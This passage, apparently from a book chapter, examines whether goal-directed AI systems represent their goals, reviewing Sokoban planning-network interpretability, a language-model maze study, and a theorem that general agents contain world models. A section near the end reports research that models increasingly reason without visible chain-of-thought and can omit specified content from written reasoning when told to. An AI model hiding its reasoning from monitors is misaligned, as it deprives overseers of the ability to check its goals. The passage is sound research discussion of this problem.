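Researchers can look for the plan directly in an artificial network. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it neither a model of what its moves would do nor a procedure for searching through them. Such networks play as if they planned. For instance, they solve more puzzles when made to stand still for a few steps first. But a large collection of learned habits might produce the same behavior.

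Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to influence what it does. They began by training probes on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own path. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to be computing a solution itself, and probes given only the board did far worse.

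The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. In some puzzles, it first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plan came closer and closer to what the agent later did.

All of this could still be a by-product of some other process that chose the moves. The researchers therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the pattern of activity that a probe had learned for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated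 the interventions with patterns from untrained probes.

| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Decoded | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Decoded | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so just disturbing the network can change its route. The decoded patterns worked much more often, especially for the agent's own route. This is good evidence that the network uses the plan the probes found.

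Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same design in more detail. Its memory has 96 *channels*, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 of them chosen at random still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

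The researchers could also work out how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights start a path next to each box and each target. Others extend the path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network had learned on ten-by-ten boards, but when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a forty-by-forty level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

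### What the network represents

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, and that its learned values differ from its reward. The agent lost 0.1 in reward for each step during training, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route is the first to connect a box with a target. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer one.

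The agent clearly represents its plan, and the plan drives what it does. It is less clear that the agent represents its goal. A few channels mark where the targets are, but no channel encodes that boxes should end up there. That lies in the weights that start a path from every target, so there is no goal condition to replace, as there is in the block-stacking program. The interventions in both studies changed the agent's routes and next moves, not its destinations. The target channels are enough if any state that guides a search towards a result counts as a represented goal. But if representing the goal requires a separate state for "put the boxes here", the network may pursue a goal it doesn't represent.

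### A language model and a useless key

Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied similar questions in a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, a maze written as text. The model had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time.

The model chose the best moves less often when the maze was larger or had more walls. Rotating the maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. So the model's moves depended on the task and not on incidental features of the layout, such as whether the goal was on the left.

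The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasteful moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same mazes without the key.

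Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this competed with the instructions. That association would be something like a second goal. But the same moves could also come from a mistaken belief. The instructions explained at length that locked doors need keys, so the model may have collected the key because it wrongly thought it would need it.

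To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained probes on its activity just before it began its written reasoning. A probe with a hidden layer identified what was in each square with about 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe. The more powerful probe may therefore have worked out part of the map itself, rather than just reading it from the model's activity. The decoded maps were vague about walls, but even in the largest mazes they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

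If the model acts on an inaccurate map, some of its bad moves should be good moves on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of its bad moves were. Many of these matches would happen by chance, which weakens the evidence, because in an open space two of the four directions often lead towards a given square. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real maze did, since 82.5 per cent of moves were best on the map and about 87 per cent were best in the maze. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. The match improved when they allowed several candidate squares, but allowing more squares also makes a chance match more likely.

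Just after the model had finished reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps had fallen from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move had risen from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Plans of five or more steps were easier to decode before the reasoning, though even then the probe got the first five steps right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model's activity seems to shift from representing where things are to representing what to do next. A researcher who looked only at the end of the reasoning would therefore find less about the goal, even if the goal had shaped the whole process.

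### Decoding and driving

As with Othello-GPT, probes alone can't show that a network uses the information they find. We can tell how hard a computer is working from the noise of its fan, but muffling the fan wouldn't slow the computer down. To show that a network uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the action changes as we would expect from the state's supposed content.

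Even a successful probe may mix information that drives action with information that doesn't. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probes in earlier work on Sokoban networks gave weight to the path channels and to channels that merely tended to be active at the same time. They tried to make a network choose a different move, either by changing the path channels or by using a probe's pattern. For the directions of boxes, changing the channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time and using the probe's pattern worked 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent.

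Arghal and colleagues tried to change the language model's moves by *activation patching*, which means copying activity from one run into another. They used pairs of mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. Copying one layer's activity never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did. In pairs with the same best move, copying left the model's move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the method wasn't just damaging the model.

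The model may still use its information about the goal despite the negative result, because if several layers hold copies, the others can make up for a change in one. The positive result also shows little. Copying every layer at the words that describe the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to giving it a different answer. We already knew that the model's moves depend on where the goal is, but we still don't know whether a particular state represents the goal and steers the moves towards it. Changing a model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, doesn't settle this question either.

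### A theorem about capable agents

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need inner representations, because the world is its own best model. A robot can look again whenever it needs to know something. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this argument doesn't fully apply to agents that handle many long tasks, because such agents must contain a model of their environment.

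The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of conditions to achieve in order, such as "reach the workshop, then press the button", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of conditions in the sequence is its depth. The agent receives the goal and everything that has happened so far as input, and outputs an action. It must be reasonably competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

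A *world model* here is an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. By the theorem, anyone who knows how the agent responds to different goals can calculate such an estimate, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. Suppose that each press of a switch turns on a lamp with some unknown probability. The agent must press the switch 100 times, and it can aim either for the lamp to come on at most $k$ times or for it to come on more than $k$ times. Each option starts with a different action, so the agent's first move shows which it has chosen. If the agent picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to about 30 and "at most $k$" after that, the probability must be about 0.3. We can infer the probability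 from the agent's choices alone, and the agent couldn't choose so well if those choices didn't depend on the probability.

With a true probability of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for depth 10,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the expected rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

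The result doesn't apply to everything that seems to pursue a goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at bringing about the very next state without containing any information about these probabilities. They also question the *good regulator theorem* (1970), which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that response could be the same for every state.

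### Why a world model is not a goal

An agent can use a world model to predict the outcomes of different actions. The model doesn't specify which outcomes to bring about, so an agent that puts out fires could use the same model as one that starts them.

Richens and colleagues' theorem takes goals as given, so it can't also show that the agent has any of its own. They compare their method with two others. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method works out the world model from a policy and the goals.

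The world model that Richens and colleagues describe also need not be an inner state in the inner-state account's sense. Their proof uses only the agent's choices, so it would apply equally to a giant table with an entry for every history and every goal. They state that they prove the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

A simpler argument comes a little closer to showing that pursuing a goal requires representing it. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch either the mug or the plate. An hour later it reaches a junction, where it has to turn left for the mug and right for the plate. If nothing in its surroundings shows which one it was told to fetch, it can turn correctly only if something inside it differs between the two cases and affects which way it turns. So an agent that can take on different goals and keep to them without reminders needs an inner state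 that carries information about the current goal and drives its actions. Whether this state represents the goal or only triggers a fixed routine depends on whether it would also lead the robot to the mug by a new route. The argument doesn't apply to a system that only ever has one goal, because its design can suit that goal without any inner state that specifies it, as the Sokoban network's weights seem to.

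### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which might seem to make their represented goals easier to find. If a model writes that it is going for the key because opening the door will require it, we have a hypothesis about both its goal and its belief.

This source of evidence is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people keep track of what models are doing are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One finding is that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. According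 to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

A model that can do this much silently could also weigh its goals silently. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so we don't know how often models do it in ordinary use.

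The trend probably won't reverse by itself. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as initial training makes them better at predicting text. Developers are already trying to improve text prediction. Written reasoning can still reveal a goal, but failing to find a goal there is now weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

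### What would settle the matter

People who think that pursuing a goal requires representing it need to say what would count as a system without such a representation. If passing Dickinson's two tests is all it takes to have one, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it. The claim becomes testable if a representation must be something researchers can find independently of those tests, such as a state they can change to redirect the system while its skills and knowledge of the world stay the same.

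A counterexample would be a system that stops working for an outcome once the outcome becomes worthless, learns when a different action produces it, and finds new routes to it, even though a full account of the system's workings includes no state that represents the outcome. The rats can't yet provide one because nobody fully understands how a rat works. The Sokoban network is a better candidate because researchers understand much of how it plans. They could raise the activity of the target channels at an empty square and see whether the agent pushes a box there, by whatever route the walls allow. If it did so in many different puzzles, the channels would be functioning as a represented goal. If the change only disrupted the agent's play, and the same happened with every other state the researchers tried, that would support the view that the goal exists only in the weights. The network would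 also have to pass the devaluation test, for example by no longer pushing boxes to targets of one colour after learning in a separate setting that they bring no reward.

The equivalent test for language models would be to find a state that is active whenever a model tries to reach the goal square. Researchers would replace it with the state for fetching the key, then check that the model fetches keys in mazes of every shape. The change should leave the model's map of the maze intact. If the replacement worked only in the mazes where researchers had found the state, that state would be closer to a trigger than to a representation of the goal.

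Repeating the tests as training goes on would also help. Bush and colleagues saved copies of their network throughout the first fifth of its training and found that it began to benefit from extra time at about the point when its plans became decodable. Adams's rats seem to have changed in the opposite direction, from acting for the food to acting out of habit. If many kinds of system became sensitive to an outcome's value just when an editable state for that outcome appeared, and lost that sensitivity when the state stopped affecting their behavior, it would be hard to deny that this sort of pursuit depends on representation.
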